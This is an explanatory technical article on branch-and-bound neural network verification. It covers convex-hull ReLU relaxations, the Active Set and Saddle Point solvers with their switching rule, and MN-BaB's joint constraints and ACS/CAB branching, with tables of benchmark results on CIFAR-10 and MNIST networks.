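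## Active Set: switching between loose and tight bounds during the search

A working verifier has to estimate the gain from each split and each cut during the search, whereas abstract models of branch-and-cut take these gains as given. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that makes these estimates. It starts with the triangle relaxation and switches to a tighter one in the parts of the tree where it estimates that having fewer subproblems will save more time than the tighter relaxation adds. The article extends a 2021 conference paper that introduced the solver Active Set.

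### The convex hull of a neuron and its inputs

The triangle bounds a ReLU's output $y$ using only its input $z = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$, regardless of which previous-layer outputs $h_i$ produced that $z$. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the affine step and the ReLU together, using the convex hull of all pairs $(h, y)$ with each $h_i$ between its own lower and upper limits.

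For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1, the upper side of the triangle is $y \le (h_1 + h_2 + 2)/2$. At $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = -1$, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 1. The convex hull has two upper sides, $y \le h_1 + 1$ and $y \le h_2 + 1$, and the second forces $y$ to 0 at this point. The triangle's upper side is the average of these two, so both relaxations allow the same maximum when the inputs are equal, such as 1 when both are 0. The hull therefore helps only where the rest of the network gives the relaxed inputs different values.

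For a neuron with many inputs, let $m_i$ and $M_i$ be the smallest and largest values of $w_i h_i$. Let $\delta$ be the yes-or-no variable of the mixed-integer program, relaxed to lie between 0 and 1. Every subset $I$ of the inputs gives one constraint:

$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} \bigl(w_i h_i - (1-\delta)\,m_i\bigr) \;+\; \delta\Bigl(b + \sum_{i \notin I} M_i\Bigr).$$

If the neuron is active ($\delta = 1$), the constraint replaces the contribution of each input outside $I$ with its largest possible value. If it is inactive ($\delta = 0$), the right side is a sum of non-negative terms and $y$ is 0. The constraint is therefore valid in both cases. The empty set and the full set together give the upper side of a triangle, and every other subset gives a new constraint. A neuron with 1,024 inputs, which is ordinary for a small image network, has $2^{1024}$ subsets.

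Given a relaxed solution, a verifier can find the most violated constraint without listing them all. It needs the subset $I$ that makes the right side smallest. Input $i$ contributes $w_i h_i - (1-\delta)m_i$ if it is in $I$ and $\delta M_i$ if it is not, and the choice for one input does not affect the others. The verifier can therefore take the smaller contribution for each input in a single pass, so the time is linear in the number of inputs. In the two-input example, the triangle's solution $h = (1, -1)$, $y = 1$ has $\delta = 0.5$. The pass leaves the first input out of $I$ and includes the second, which gives $y \le h_2 + 1$.

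In the journal version of their paper, Anderson and colleagues report that their formulations substantially reduced solving times when they verified image classifiers as mixed-integer programs. But the original constraints use limits on $z$ derived from the previous layer alone, which can be much looser than limits computed through the whole network. De Palma and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, in which the supposedly tighter relaxation has a lower bound of −1.2857, looser than the triangle relaxation's −1.2273. They fix this by keeping the triangle constraints, with the better limits, alongside Anderson's.

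### One neuron or several

Whether Active Set's relaxation is single-neuron or multi-neuron depends on the definition. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and De Palma and colleagues call it single-neuron. Each constraint has a single ReLU output, and none restricts how the outputs of one layer vary together. But each constraint also ties that output to many neurons in the previous layer, so it is a multi-neuron constraint if the term covers any linear constraint on several neurons. Under that definition, Active Set belongs with MN-BaB, the multi-neuron verifier of Ferrari and colleagues.

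The two small networks from earlier show the difference from k-ReLU, which groups neurons within a layer. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, each neuron has only one input, so the hull is just the triangle and does not capture $y_1 = y_2$, which k-ReLU captures. For the maximum of two numbers, $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the hull includes the constraint $y \le 1 - x_2$, which gives the exact upper bound, while k-ReLU does not.

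Tjandraatmadja and colleagues eliminated $\delta$ and described the hull directly in terms of $h$ and $y$, while keeping linear-time separation. They proved that the triangle's error relative to the hull can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They also built two incomplete verifiers. FastC2V propagates bounds, replacing a neuron's upper line with a violated constraint from the hull, and OptC2V adds the constraints to a linear program in three rounds.

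On a handwritten-digit network with six layers of 100 neurons, ordinary bound propagation (DeepPoly) proved 160 of the first 1,000 test images robust, taking 0.7 seconds per image. FastC2V proved 279 at 8.7 seconds per image. The full triangle linear program proved only 201 at 50.5 seconds, so using one well-chosen constraint per neuron proved more images than solving the looser relaxation exactly. FastC2V beat the triangle program on six of the seven networks tested. OptC2V proved 429 images at 137 seconds each, close to the 441 proved by kPoly, the verifier based on k-ReLU. OptC2V proved more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks.

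### Three solvers

Two minutes per bound is too slow for a branch-and-bound search, so De Palma and colleagues use multipliers instead of a linear-programming solver, much as beta-CROWN does for split conditions. They give each constraint a non-negative multiplier that penalizes violations in the objective. They can then drop the constraints themselves and keep only the lower and upper limits on each variable. This makes the minimum easy to compute, because each hidden variable takes one of its limits depending on the sign of its coefficient. Here too, the bound is sound after every step, and the solver runs on a GPU.

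Big-M takes the least computation of the three solvers. It has multipliers only for the triangle constraints and raises the bound by gradient ascent. If it runs long enough, its bound approaches the optimum of the triangle linear program.

Active Set continues from there:

1. Run Big-M for a number of steps.
2. Take the current minimiser and find the most violated hull constraint for every neuron.
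3. Give these constraints multipliers, starting at zero, and resume gradient ascent on all multipliers together.
4. After a fixed number of steps, add more constraints in the same way.

A textbook cutting-plane method solves each relaxation to optimality before looking for the next cut. Active Set adds constraints before reaching the optimum, and in tests with equal time budgets, adding them earlier tended to give better bounds. The choice of constraints mattered far more than the timing. When De Palma and colleagues chose constraints at random, the bounds were barely better than those from the triangle relaxation.

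In tests without splitting, Active Set used at most seven extra constraints per neuron. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, 600 steps gave a better average bound than a linear program with one extra constraint per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Each step is slower than a Big-M step because a hull constraint uses only some of a neuron's weights, and the selection differs from neuron to neuron. Standard convolution routines apply the same weights everywhere in the image, so the solver needs a slower custom version.

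Memory use also grows with every constraint. Saddle Point, the third solver, avoids this by capping the total of each neuron's multipliers. With this cap, a Frank-Wolfe-type optimisation method can move at each step towards a point where at most one of a neuron's hull multipliers is non-zero. The bound depends on the multipliers only through a few sums per neuron, so the solver stores those sums and discards the individual values. It can therefore use all the hull constraints with memory linear in the size of the network. However, the best multipliers may exceed the caps. Searching for large enough caps would take too long, so the solver sets them by a rule of thumb, which may loosen the bound.

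Saddle Point usually did worse than Active Set in short runs but caught up in longer ones. It did clearly better on a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, where the GPU could fit only one Active Set constraint per neuron.

### The rule for switching

The tighter relaxation wastes time on a property that a few splits would settle anyway. De Palma and colleagues therefore estimate, for each subproblem, how large a tree each method would still need. The estimate uses four numbers:

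- $l$, the loose bound on the parent subproblem, which is negative
- $r$, a moving average of how much a split has raised the bound so far
- $g$, the amount by which the tight method beat the loose one on the original problem
- $c$, a rough figure for how many times longer the tight method takes

If every split raises the bound by $r$, the loose method needs $-l/r$ more levels of splitting, and the tight method needs $-(l+g)/r$. A complete binary tree of that depth has

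$$N_{\text{loose}} = 2^{-l/r + 1} - 1, \qquad N_{\text{tight}} = 2^{-(l+g)/r + 1} - 1$$

nodes. The verifier switches to the tight method when $N_{\text{loose}}/N_{\text{tight}} > c$, and then uses it for that subproblem and everything below it.

Suppose the parent's bound is −1, each split raises the bound by 0.1, and the tight method adds 0.3 to the loose bound. The loose tree has ten more levels and 2,047 nodes, while the tight tree has seven and 255. Switching saves time if a tight bound takes less than about eight times as long to compute as a loose one. For large trees, the ratio of node counts is close to $2^{g/r}$, where $g$ is the tight method's gain and $r$ is the gain per split. If a tight bound takes $c$ times as long as a loose one, switching therefore saves time when the tighter bound removes more than about $\log_2 c$ levels of splitting. If the parent's bound is only −0.1,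 the loose tree has an expected three nodes. The tight method can at best reduce this to one, so with $c = 5$ the verifier stays with the loose bound.

The estimate is crude because it assumes that the advantage measured on the original problem holds everywhere in the tree and that all branches have equal depth. It does adapt helpfully during the search, since splits usually gain less at greater depth, which lowers $r$ and makes the tight method more attractive.

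De Palma and colleagues also save time on the intermediate bounds by computing them with two very fast methods and keeping the better result. *Improved Branch and Bound*, a related paper with De Palma as its first author, also uses little computation for branching and intermediate bounds, although its discussion suggests that using stronger solvers selectively for these steps could speed up verification further.

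### Results on three image networks

The main experiment used three CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness: Base, with 3,172 ReLUs, Wide, with 6,244, and Deep, with 6,756. Each network had 100 properties to verify, all of them true, with a limit of one hour per property. The same networks form the oval20 benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues later used to compare GCP-CROWN with Active Set.

The size of each input region in the dataset was tuned to exclude the easiest properties, those that the triangle linear program could prove without splitting. This favours tighter relaxations.

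All the GPU solvers ran inside the same search, with BaBSR choosing the splits. They bounded 300 subproblems at a time on Base and 200 on the other two. Each cell below gives the average time in seconds, the average number of subproblems and the number of timeouts out of 100.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M only | 827 / 68,582 / 19 | 534 / 35,877 / 12 | 253 / 9,347 / 4 |
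| Active Set only, 100 steps | 422 / 9,472 / 7 | 170 / 1,873 / 3 | 227 / 2,302 / 2 |
| Switching, Active Set 100 steps | 415 / 10,449 / 7 | 163 / 2,402 / 3 | 200 / 2,710 / 2 |
| Switching, Active Set 600 steps | 360 / 4,806 / 6 | 181 / 1,404 / 3 | 148 / 1,062 / 1 |
| Switching, Active Set 1,650 steps | 463 / 7,485 / 6 | 286 / 1,635 / 3 | 251 / 1,119 / 1 |
| Switching, Saddle Point 1,000 steps | 382 / 5,673 / 7 | 417 / 1,901 / 7 | 541 / 2,552 / 7 |
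| Switching, Saddle Point 4,000 steps | 435 / 4,860 / 7 | 403 / 1,703 / 3 | 483 / 1,444 / 4 |
| Linear programs, one cut per neuron | 949 / 1,572 / 15 | 762 / 514 / 6 | 800 / 392 / 2 |
| Fast-and-Complete | 712 / 9,801 / 16 | 351 / 8,700 / 8 | 57 / 2,239 / 1 |

The first two rows compare the relaxations directly. On Base, Active Set needed about a seventh as many subproblems as Big-M and half the time, which implies that each bound took 3.7 times as long. On Wide, it needed a nineteenth as many subproblems, each took about six times as long, and it finished three times faster. On Deep, it needed a quarter as many subproblems, but each took 3.6 times as long, so the tighter relaxation saved only about 10% of the time. These ratios probably understate the saving, because Big-M timed out more often and its unfinished trees would have grown further.

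Most of the improvement in average time comes from having fewer timeouts. If each timeout counts as a full hour, Big-M's 19 timeouts on Base account for 684 seconds of its 827-second average, and Active Set's seven account for 252 seconds of its 422-second average. Active Set's main benefit was therefore proving 12 more properties within the time limit.

Switching was slightly faster than using Active Set everywhere. It visited between 10% and 28% more subproblems but took 2% less time on Base, 4% less on Wide and 12% less on Deep, with the same number of timeouts. Tight bounds were not worth computing at every subproblem, even on properties chosen to be hard. Switching should help more in ordinary use, where many properties need only a few splits.

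### How tight is tight enough

In the rows with more steps, the verifier spends longer on each bound. Going from 100 to 600 Active Set steps halved the number of subproblems on Base and cut the time by 13%. On Deep, it cut subproblems by 61% and time by 26%. On Wide, it cut subproblems by 42%, but this did not make up for the extra time spent on each bound, and the average time rose by 11%. De Palma and colleagues report that the 600-step version was faster on the harder properties and slower on the easier ones.

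At 1,650 steps the verifier was slower than at 600 on all three networks. It also visited more subproblems, which is odd for a method with tighter bounds. The switching rule probably explains part of this, because a bound that takes more computation raises $c$, so the verifier stays with Big-M for longer.

Saddle Point came close to Active Set on the Base network but was far behind on the other two. It remains an option when memory is short, which happens sooner in branch-and-bound because every subproblem in a batch needs its own multipliers.

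The linear programs with one cut per neuron had the smallest trees and the longest times of any method in the table. On Base, each subproblem took about 0.6 seconds, more than 13 times as long as with Active Set. The linear programs ran on six processor cores instead of a GPU, so the difference in time reflects the hardware as well as the algorithm. De Palma and colleagues also gave the hull constraints to a general mixed-integer solver, which timed out on 82, 64 and 91 of the 100 properties.

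Fast-and-Complete, the verifier of Xu and colleagues, uses no joint constraints, but on Deep it visited about as many subproblems as Active Set with 100 steps and took a quarter of the time. It tightens the intermediate bounds together with the final one, which seems to have been as effective as joint constraints on this network. On the harder properties of Base and Wide, however, it had more than twice as many timeouts as Active Set. De Palma and colleagues suggest combining the two, with Fast-and-Complete as the loose method and Active Set as the tight one.

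Another experiment limited how much each verifier could split and counted how many of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images it could prove robust. An earlier GPU solver for the triangle relaxation proved 401 images in 2.5 seconds each, using at most five batches of subproblems. Without any splitting, kPoly proved 399 in 86 seconds each and OptC2V proved 398 in 105, according to their own papers. A few batches of splits therefore proved about as many images as the joint constraints, apparently in a small fraction of the time, though the hardware differed. Active Set proved 434 images in 7 seconds each, using up to ten batches. That is twice the triangle solver's limit, so the tighter relaxation does not account for all 33 extra images.

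## MN-BaB: joint constraints at every subproblem

MN-BaB, the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, uses joint constraints throughout the search. It takes these constraints from PRIMA, which groups neurons within a layer. Active Set, by contrast, did slightly better when the verifier switched to joint constraints only where it predicted a saving.

Müller and colleagues had already compared PRIMA with beta-CROWN. On one CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA proved 57 of 100 images robust at 88 seconds per image, while beta-CROWN proved 43 at 220 seconds per image. On a larger network, beta-CROWN was slightly ahead, with 46 images to 43. PRIMA spent most of its time in a CPU-based linear-programming solver, and Müller and colleagues suggested combining its constraints with a GPU solver like beta-CROWN's. MN-BaB does this within a branch-and-bound search.

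### A joint constraint for two neurons

The PRIMA paper works through a small example. Two neurons have inputs that satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$ and $z_2 \le 1.2$. The upper sides of their triangles are $y_1 \le 0.5z_1 + 1$ and $y_2 \le 0.375z_2 + 0.75$, and PRIMA adds the joint constraint

$$2y_1 + 2y_2 - z_1 - z_2 \;\le\; 2.$$

For a ReLU, $2y - z$ equals $|z|$, so this is the condition $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$ written linearly in the inputs and outputs. When both inputs are 0, the triangles allow the two outputs to sum to as much as 1.75. The joint constraint lowers this maximum to 1.

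Müller and colleagues generated such constraints for a group of four neurons in less than 50 milliseconds, compared with several minutes for the exact convex hull. They still used groups of three in all their experiments because many small groups worked better than a few large ones.

### Adding the constraints to the backward pass

MN-BaB works back from the output one layer at a time, as beta-CROWN does. Suppose it has reached a ReLU layer and has the lower bound $a^\top y + c$ in terms of that layer's outputs. Write the layer's joint constraints together as $Py + Qz \le p$, with one row for each constraint. The example has one row, with $P = (2, 2)$, $Q = (-1, -1)$ and $p = 2$. The verifier then takes three steps:

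1. It adds $\gamma^\top(Py + Qz - p)$, with a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$ for each joint constraint. The weights on the outputs change from $a$ to $a' = a + P^\top\gamma$, and some terms in $z$ appear.
2. It replaces each output $y_j$ with a line from the triangle, as in ordinary bound propagation, but chooses the line by the sign of the new weight $a'_j$.
3. It adds beta-CROWN's split terms, written here as $\beta^\top S z$. The diagonal matrix $S$ has the entry −1 for a neuron split to $z \ge 0$, 1 for a neuron split to $z < 0$, and 0 for all others.

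Together they give

$$a^\top y + c \;\ge\; \bigl(a'^\top D + \gamma^\top Q + \beta^\top S\bigr)\,z \;+\; a'^\top b - \gamma^\top p + c.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ and the vector $b$ hold the slopes and intercepts from the second step.

The joint constraints have to come first because they involve $y$, which the second step removes. Adding them first also changes the weights, and therefore how much of the triangles' error enters the bound.

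Suppose the backward expression for the two example neurons is $-y_1 - y_2$. With triangles alone, it becomes $-0.5z_1 - 0.375z_2 - 1.75$, which falls as low as −2.75 over the allowed inputs. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first step gives

$$-y_1 - y_2 + \tfrac12\,(2y_1 + 2y_2 - z_1 - z_2 - 2) \;=\; -0.5z_1 - 0.5z_2 - 1.$$

Both outputs have cancelled, so no triangle is needed. The minimum is now −2, which is also the true minimum of $-y_1 - y_2$.

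The same method works for linear constraints that connect neurons in different layers if the verifier adds them at the start of the backward pass. GCP-CROWN uses such constraints, but MN-BaB does not.

### Why any non-negative multipliers are safe

The argument is the same as for $\beta$ in beta-CROWN. At any input in the subproblem, the true values satisfy every joint constraint, so every row of $Py + Qz - p$ is at most zero. Adding non-negative multiples of these rows therefore cannot raise the expression, and it remains a valid lower bound.

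The bound is correct for any nonnegative multiplier, even a poorly chosen one. In the two-neuron example, $\gamma = 2$ gives a bound of −4 even with the best slopes, which is worse than ignoring the constraint but still correct. A negative multiplier would invalidate the argument because the added term could then be positive.

MN-BaB optimises $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together by gradient ascent. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 recovers the single-neuron bound, so the best bound with joint constraints is at least as tight. Completeness comes from the splits and $\beta$, as in beta-CROWN, and doesn't depend on the joint constraints.

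At each subproblem, the verifier first computes a quick bound with fixed slopes and then the optimised one. It also checks for a counterexample at the corner of the box where the final linear expression is smallest. Before starting the search, it runs two gradient-based attacks to look for counterexamples.

### Intermediate bounds and memory

The verifier computes the limits $l$ and $u$ of the hidden neurons with the same three-step procedure. Optimizing every limit separately would require two complete sets of multipliers per neuron. To save memory, Ferrari and colleagues use one set for all the lower limits in a layer and another for all the upper limits. This sharing makes the limits somewhat looser.

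GPU memory also limits how many subproblems fit in a batch. After a split, MN-BaB recomputes the bounds in all later layers, so an early split needs more memory than a late one. On ResNet6-A, a CIFAR-10 network with 10,340 neurons in six activation layers, the batch size ranged from 4 subproblems for splits in the first two layers to 100 for splits in the last. De Palma and colleagues ran Active Set on networks of similar or smaller size in batches of 200 to 300, but they computed the intermediate bounds with much faster methods.

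### Choosing a neuron from the multipliers

BaBSR and FSB estimate how much a split would improve a single-neuron bound. Ferrari and colleagues argue that these estimates may be misleading once joint constraints have removed part of the error. Their replacement, Active Constraint Score branching (ACS), uses the multipliers that the verifier has just optimised. The score of neuron $j$ in a layer is

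$$s_j = \bigl|\gamma^\top P\bigr|_j + \bigl|\gamma^\top Q\bigr|_j.$$

A positive multiplier after optimisation indicates that the constraint is active, so the relaxed solution lies on its boundary. The multiplier times the constraint's coefficients gives the bound's sensitivity to each neuron's input and output through that constraint. ACS picks the neuron with the highest total across constraints. Splitting this neuron makes its relaxation exact, which should tighten all the important constraints that contain it. Computing the score requires no further backward pass.

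With $\gamma = 0.5$, ACS gives each neuron in the two-neuron example a score of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, even though the bound is already exact and splitting either neuron would gain nothing. A high score shows that the bound depends on a neuron's joint constraints, but those constraints may already have removed some or all of the error. BaBSR also gives both neurons positive scores, 1 and 0.75, which are the heights of their triangles. ACS gives 0 to any neuron outside the active constraints, however loose its triangle is. Experiments are therefore needed to judge whether ACS is a good rule.

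Other work supports using the current solution to choose neurons. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) selects a few neurons to encode exactly in a mixed-integer program. Ten neurons chosen by a score computed from the solved linear relaxation were enough to reach an accuracy that took 22 neurons chosen by a score adapted from FSB. But the same solution-based ranking was slow when used as a fixed order for the solver's own splits, taking 759 seconds in one test against 253 for the FSB-based order. The ranking fitted only one branch of the search. MN-BaB re-optimises its multipliers in each subproblem, so its scores can change from branch to branch.

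### Dividing the gain by the cost

A branching rule is normally designed to find the split that improves the bound most, regardless of how long the new bounds take to compute. Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB) divides the branching score by an estimate of that time and picks the neuron with the highest ratio. It works with any branching score, including BaBSR.

Ferrari and colleagues estimate the cost by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of the computation. For a split in layer $k$ of an $L$-layer network, the estimate is

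$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{L} 2\,d_i\,C_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neurons in layer $i$ and $C_i$ is the cost of a backward pass from that layer to the input. The factor of 2 covers the lower and upper limits. In $C_i$, a fully connected layer counts as many operations as it has weights, and a convolutional layer as many as its neurons times the area of its filter. A ReLU layer counts one for each neuron and one for each joint constraint, so joint constraints make all passes through their layer more costly.

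ConvSmall, the smallest CIFAR-10 network in the study, has layers of 3,600, 1,152 and 100 neurons. After a split in the first layer, the verifier recomputes bounds for 1,252 neurons. After a split in the second, it recomputes them for only 100, and after a split in the third, it recomputes only the output bound. CAB therefore chooses a first-layer split only when its estimated gain is much larger than that of a later split.

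The estimate covers only the next step and ignores how a split changes the computation needed for the subtree below it. CAB would also make no difference in a verifier that computes intermediate bounds only once, like the one in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, because every split takes the same amount of computation.

### Tests with and without each component

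To measure what each part contributes, Ferrari and colleagues used two residual networks, convolutional networks with connections that skip some layers. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture, but they trained B against a stronger attack and larger changes to its images (8/255 instead of 4/255). This regularises B, making it easier to verify but less accurate. Of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, A classifies 84 correctly and B 79.

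The task was to prove, within 600 seconds per image, that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 cannot alter the predicted class. Attacks found counterexamples for some images, which left at most 75 provable on A and 71 on B. Each cell gives the number of images proved and the average time in seconds.

| Splitting rule | Joint constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | No | 30 / 0.4 | 58 / 0.7 |
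| No splitting | Yes | 39 / 13.2 | 61 / 4.1 |
| BaBSR | No | 42 / 247.1 | 61 / 78.3 |
| BaBSR + CAB | No | 46 / 219.3 | 63 / 64.9 |
| FSB | Yes | 45 / 239.7 | 64 / 67.0 |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47 / 212.8 | 63 / 65.5 |
| BaBSR + CAB | Yes | 48 / 202.7 | 65 / 51.1 |
| ACS | Yes | 51 / 186.4 | 65 / 52.0 |
| ACS + CAB | Yes | 55 / 170.7 | 67 / 37.8 |

On ResNet6-A, joint constraints alone proved nine more images than the plain bound, splitting alone proved 12 more, and the two together proved 17 more. Joint constraints therefore added five images when combined with splitting, compared with nine without it. Either method alone could prove at least four of the extra images, assuming that the combination proves everything each method proves alone. On ResNet6-B, each method alone added three images and both together added five.

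Tightness and splitting therefore partly substitute for each other, but on A each method verified some images within the time limit that the other could not.

On B, joint constraints without splitting proved 61 images in an average of 4.1 seconds each, while splitting without joint constraints proved the same number in an average of 78.3 seconds. These averages are hard to compare because an incomplete verifier stops after one bound, whereas a complete one can keep splitting until the time limit. A fairer comparison would count the images the splitting search had proved after four seconds, but that count can't be worked out from the averages.

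### Far fewer subproblems, slightly less time

Joint constraints reduced the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude on both networks. A blog post by ETH SRI reports an average reduction of two orders of magnitude on ResNet6-A. The mean time with BaBSR on that network fell by only 14%, from 247 to 213 seconds.

Each bound takes longer to compute, but timeouts affect the mean time more, as they did for Active Set. With BaBSR and no joint constraints, 33 images on ResNet6-A were neither proved nor refuted. If each ran for the full 600 seconds, they account for at least 198 seconds of the 247-second mean. With joint constraints, there were 28 such images, accounting for at least 168 of the 213 seconds. The five images that no longer timed out account for nearly all of the improvement in the mean.

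The subproblem count treats such images differently. For each property, Ferrari and colleagues counted how many subproblems the two versions needed to reach the same lower bound, leaving out properties that both proved before any split. The target was 0 if both proved the property, and otherwise the lower of their two final bounds. Suppose the single-neuron search runs out of time at a bound of −0.2, while the search with joint constraints passes −0.2 after a hundredth as many subproblems and runs out of time at −0.05. The joint constraints then reduce the count a hundredfold, although both runs took 600 seconds and neither proved the property.

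Times for individual properties are more informative than the mean. The joint constraints and ACS made little difference on easy properties, but on the hardest ones the version with BaBSR and single-neuron bounds took up to 33 times as long as the version with joint constraints and ACS.

### How much longer a joint bound takes

The ratios of 33 for ResNet6-A and 6 for ResNet6-B in the earlier cost model come from the rows without splitting. Only these rows measure the extra computation directly.

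The ratios differ surprisingly for two networks with the same architecture, probably because the averages include images that the quick bound settles immediately. The single-neuron bound and the attacks left 45 images unresolved on A and 13 on B. If all the extra time went into these images, it was about 28 seconds per image on A and 26 on B. A joint bound on a hard image would then take about as long on either network, and B's ratio would be lower because it has fewer hard images.

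The ratio may be different again inside the search, because the first bound includes the time to generate the constraints and compute limits for every layer, whereas a subproblem needs new limits only in the layers after the split. If the ratio is roughly 33, a search with 100 times fewer subproblems would be about three times faster, and one with 1,000 times fewer would be about 30 times faster, provided both searches finish and use the GPU equally well.

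The comparison with single-neuron search may overstate the benefit of joint constraints. Ferrari and colleagues list one set of batch sizes for each network. If they used the same sizes without joint constraints, the single-neuron search ran with smaller batches than it could have.

### Separating the constraints from the branching rule

The paper reports that joint constraints verify 20% more images on ResNet6-A in 22% less time. These figures match the comparison between the version with joint constraints and ACS, which verifies 55 images, and the version with neither, which verifies 46. Both versions use CAB. The 20% increase therefore reflects the combined effect of joint constraints and ACS.

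With BaBSR as the splitting rule, adding joint constraints raised the number of proved images from 42 to 47 (12%) without CAB and from 46 to 48 (4%) with it. Replacing BaBSR with ACS then added four images without CAB and seven with it. Slides from a talk by Ferrari and colleagues list the gains from joint constraints and ACS separately, as 12% and 9%, which match the steps from 42 to 47 and from 47 to 51. The blog post gives a larger figure of 31%, which matches the increase from 42 to 55 and so includes the effect of CAB.

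On ResNet6-B, the paper reports a gain of 6%, from 63 to 67 images. Joint constraints account for two of the four extra images and ACS for the other two.

ACS depends on the joint constraints because it computes its scores from $\gamma$, which doesn't exist without them. Some of its gain is therefore an indirect benefit of the constraints, which tighten the bound and also guide the choice of where to split. Ferrari and colleagues found that ACS needed fewer subproblems than BaBSR on about three quarters of the properties on A and on all of them on B. The reduction was another one to two orders of magnitude, and the mean time fell by 12% on A and 21% on B.

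Adding CAB to the plain BaBSR search on A proved four more images without tightening any bound, almost as many as the five gained from the joint constraints. With ACS, CAB made the search faster on every property, by around 50% on average. The effect on mean times is again smaller, 8% on A and 27% on B, because some images timed out.

With joint constraints, FSB verified 45 images on A and BaBSR verified 47. FSB tests its shortlisted splits with quick single-neuron bounds, so its choice does not account for what the joint constraints have already achieved. However, the difference is only two images, and FSB did better than BaBSR on B.

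### Comparison with other verifiers

Ferrari and colleagues also compared MN-BaB with OVAL, ERAN and beta-CROWN. OVAL is the branch-and-bound framework that includes Active Set. ERAN combines PRIMA's constraints with a partial mixed-integer encoding, in which only some neurons have a binary variable. Most of the beta-CROWN figures on the older networks come from Wang and colleagues, so differences in hardware may affect those times.

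The table covers three networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and five for CIFAR-10, including all the ResNets. Each cell gives the verified accuracy in percent and the average time in seconds. The "upper limit" is the share of images that were classified correctly and survived all attacks. The ResNet rows use 100 images and the others 1,000.

| Network | Upper limit | ERAN | OVAL | beta-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR + CAB | MN-BaB, ACS + CAB |
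|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2 | 73.2 / 38.4 | 69.8 / 26.2 | 71.6 / 46 | 71.0 / 21.3 | 70.3 / 26.2 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 78.6 | 78.6 / 6.0 | – | 77.7 / 78 | 78.3 / 20.8 | 77.2 / 46.2 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 37.3 | 0.5 / 142.0 | – | – | 19.2 / 86.2 | 17.6 / 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 48.1 | 47.2 / 54.4 | 46.2 / 17.7 | 46.3 / 18 | 46.1 / 16.4 | 45.8 / 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 55.0 | 48.2 / 128.1 | 50.6 / 42.0 | 50.3 / 55 | 49.4 / 49.5 | 51.5 / 37.0 |
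| ResNet6-A | 75 | 45 / 114.6 | – | 52 / 263.4 | 48 / 202.7 | 55 / 170.7 |
| ResNet6-B | 71 | 66 / 48.6 | – | 67 / 105.7 | 65 / 51.1 | 67 / 37.8 |
| ResNet8-A | 70 | 11 / 362.5 | – | 18 / 497.3 | 19 / 390.7 | 23 / 371.0 |

A dash means that the tool did not support the network, ran out of memory or failed with errors.

On ResNet6-A, MN-BaB without joint constraints proved at most 46 images, while beta-CROWN, which also uses single-neuron bounds, proved 52. Beta-CROWN also beat MN-BaB with joint constraints and BaBSR branching. MN-BaB's gains over its own single-neuron version in the earlier tests are therefore partly gains over a weaker verifier than beta-CROWN. The full MN-BaB proved three more images than beta-CROWN on ResNet6-A and the same number on ResNet6-B. On ResNet8-A it proved 23 instead of 18, which matches the 28% gain that the paper's abstract gives as its largest. Its average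 time was also shorter on all three networks, by between a quarter and two thirds.

Tools using the two kinds of joint constraint gave similar results. On the three networks where OVAL ran, OVAL was 1.2 points behind the better version of MN-BaB on MNIST ConvSmall, 0.1 ahead on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall and 0.9 behind on CIFAR-10 ConvBig. The tools also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from these results which kind of constraint is better.

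The ACS splitting rule did worse than BaBSR on all three MNIST networks and on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, but better on CIFAR-10 ConvBig and the three ResNets. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that neurons interact more in the larger, harder networks, so more joint constraints are active and the ACS scores are more informative. ACS did worse on MNIST ConvSuper even though that network has 88,500 neurons, more than any other in the table, but its creators trained it with a method designed to make verification easier.

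### Where mixed-integer programming won

On three of the older benchmark networks, ERAN verified more images than any branch-and-bound tool. It decided every image on MNIST ConvSmall and ConvBig, and all but about 1% on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. On MNIST ConvBig it took six seconds per image, less than a third of MN-BaB's best time. Ferrari and colleagues call these results perhaps surprising, because these networks were standard tests for tools that were supposed to be more advanced.

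ERAN's success is not evidence against splitting, because ERAN also combines splitting with joint constraints. It uses Gurobi, a general commercial solver that runs its own branch-and-bound search over the yes-or-no variables. In the PRIMA experiments on convolutional networks, Müller and colleagues encoded only some of the neurons in the last one or two fully connected layers with these variables and used joint constraints for the rest.

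This approach performed much worse on harder networks. On MNIST ConvSuper, ERAN verified 0.5% of images and MN-BaB verified 19.2%. On ResNet8-A, ERAN verified fewer than half as many as MN-BaB. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that the small and heavily regularised networks are poor tests for new verifiers, which should be able to handle more accurate networks. A new verifier has little room to improve on a benchmark that a general solver can finish in under a minute per image.

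Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that MN-BaB came second and that its team picked a mode by hand for each benchmark. The choices included a full mixed-integer encoding and input splits as well as the usual neuron splits.

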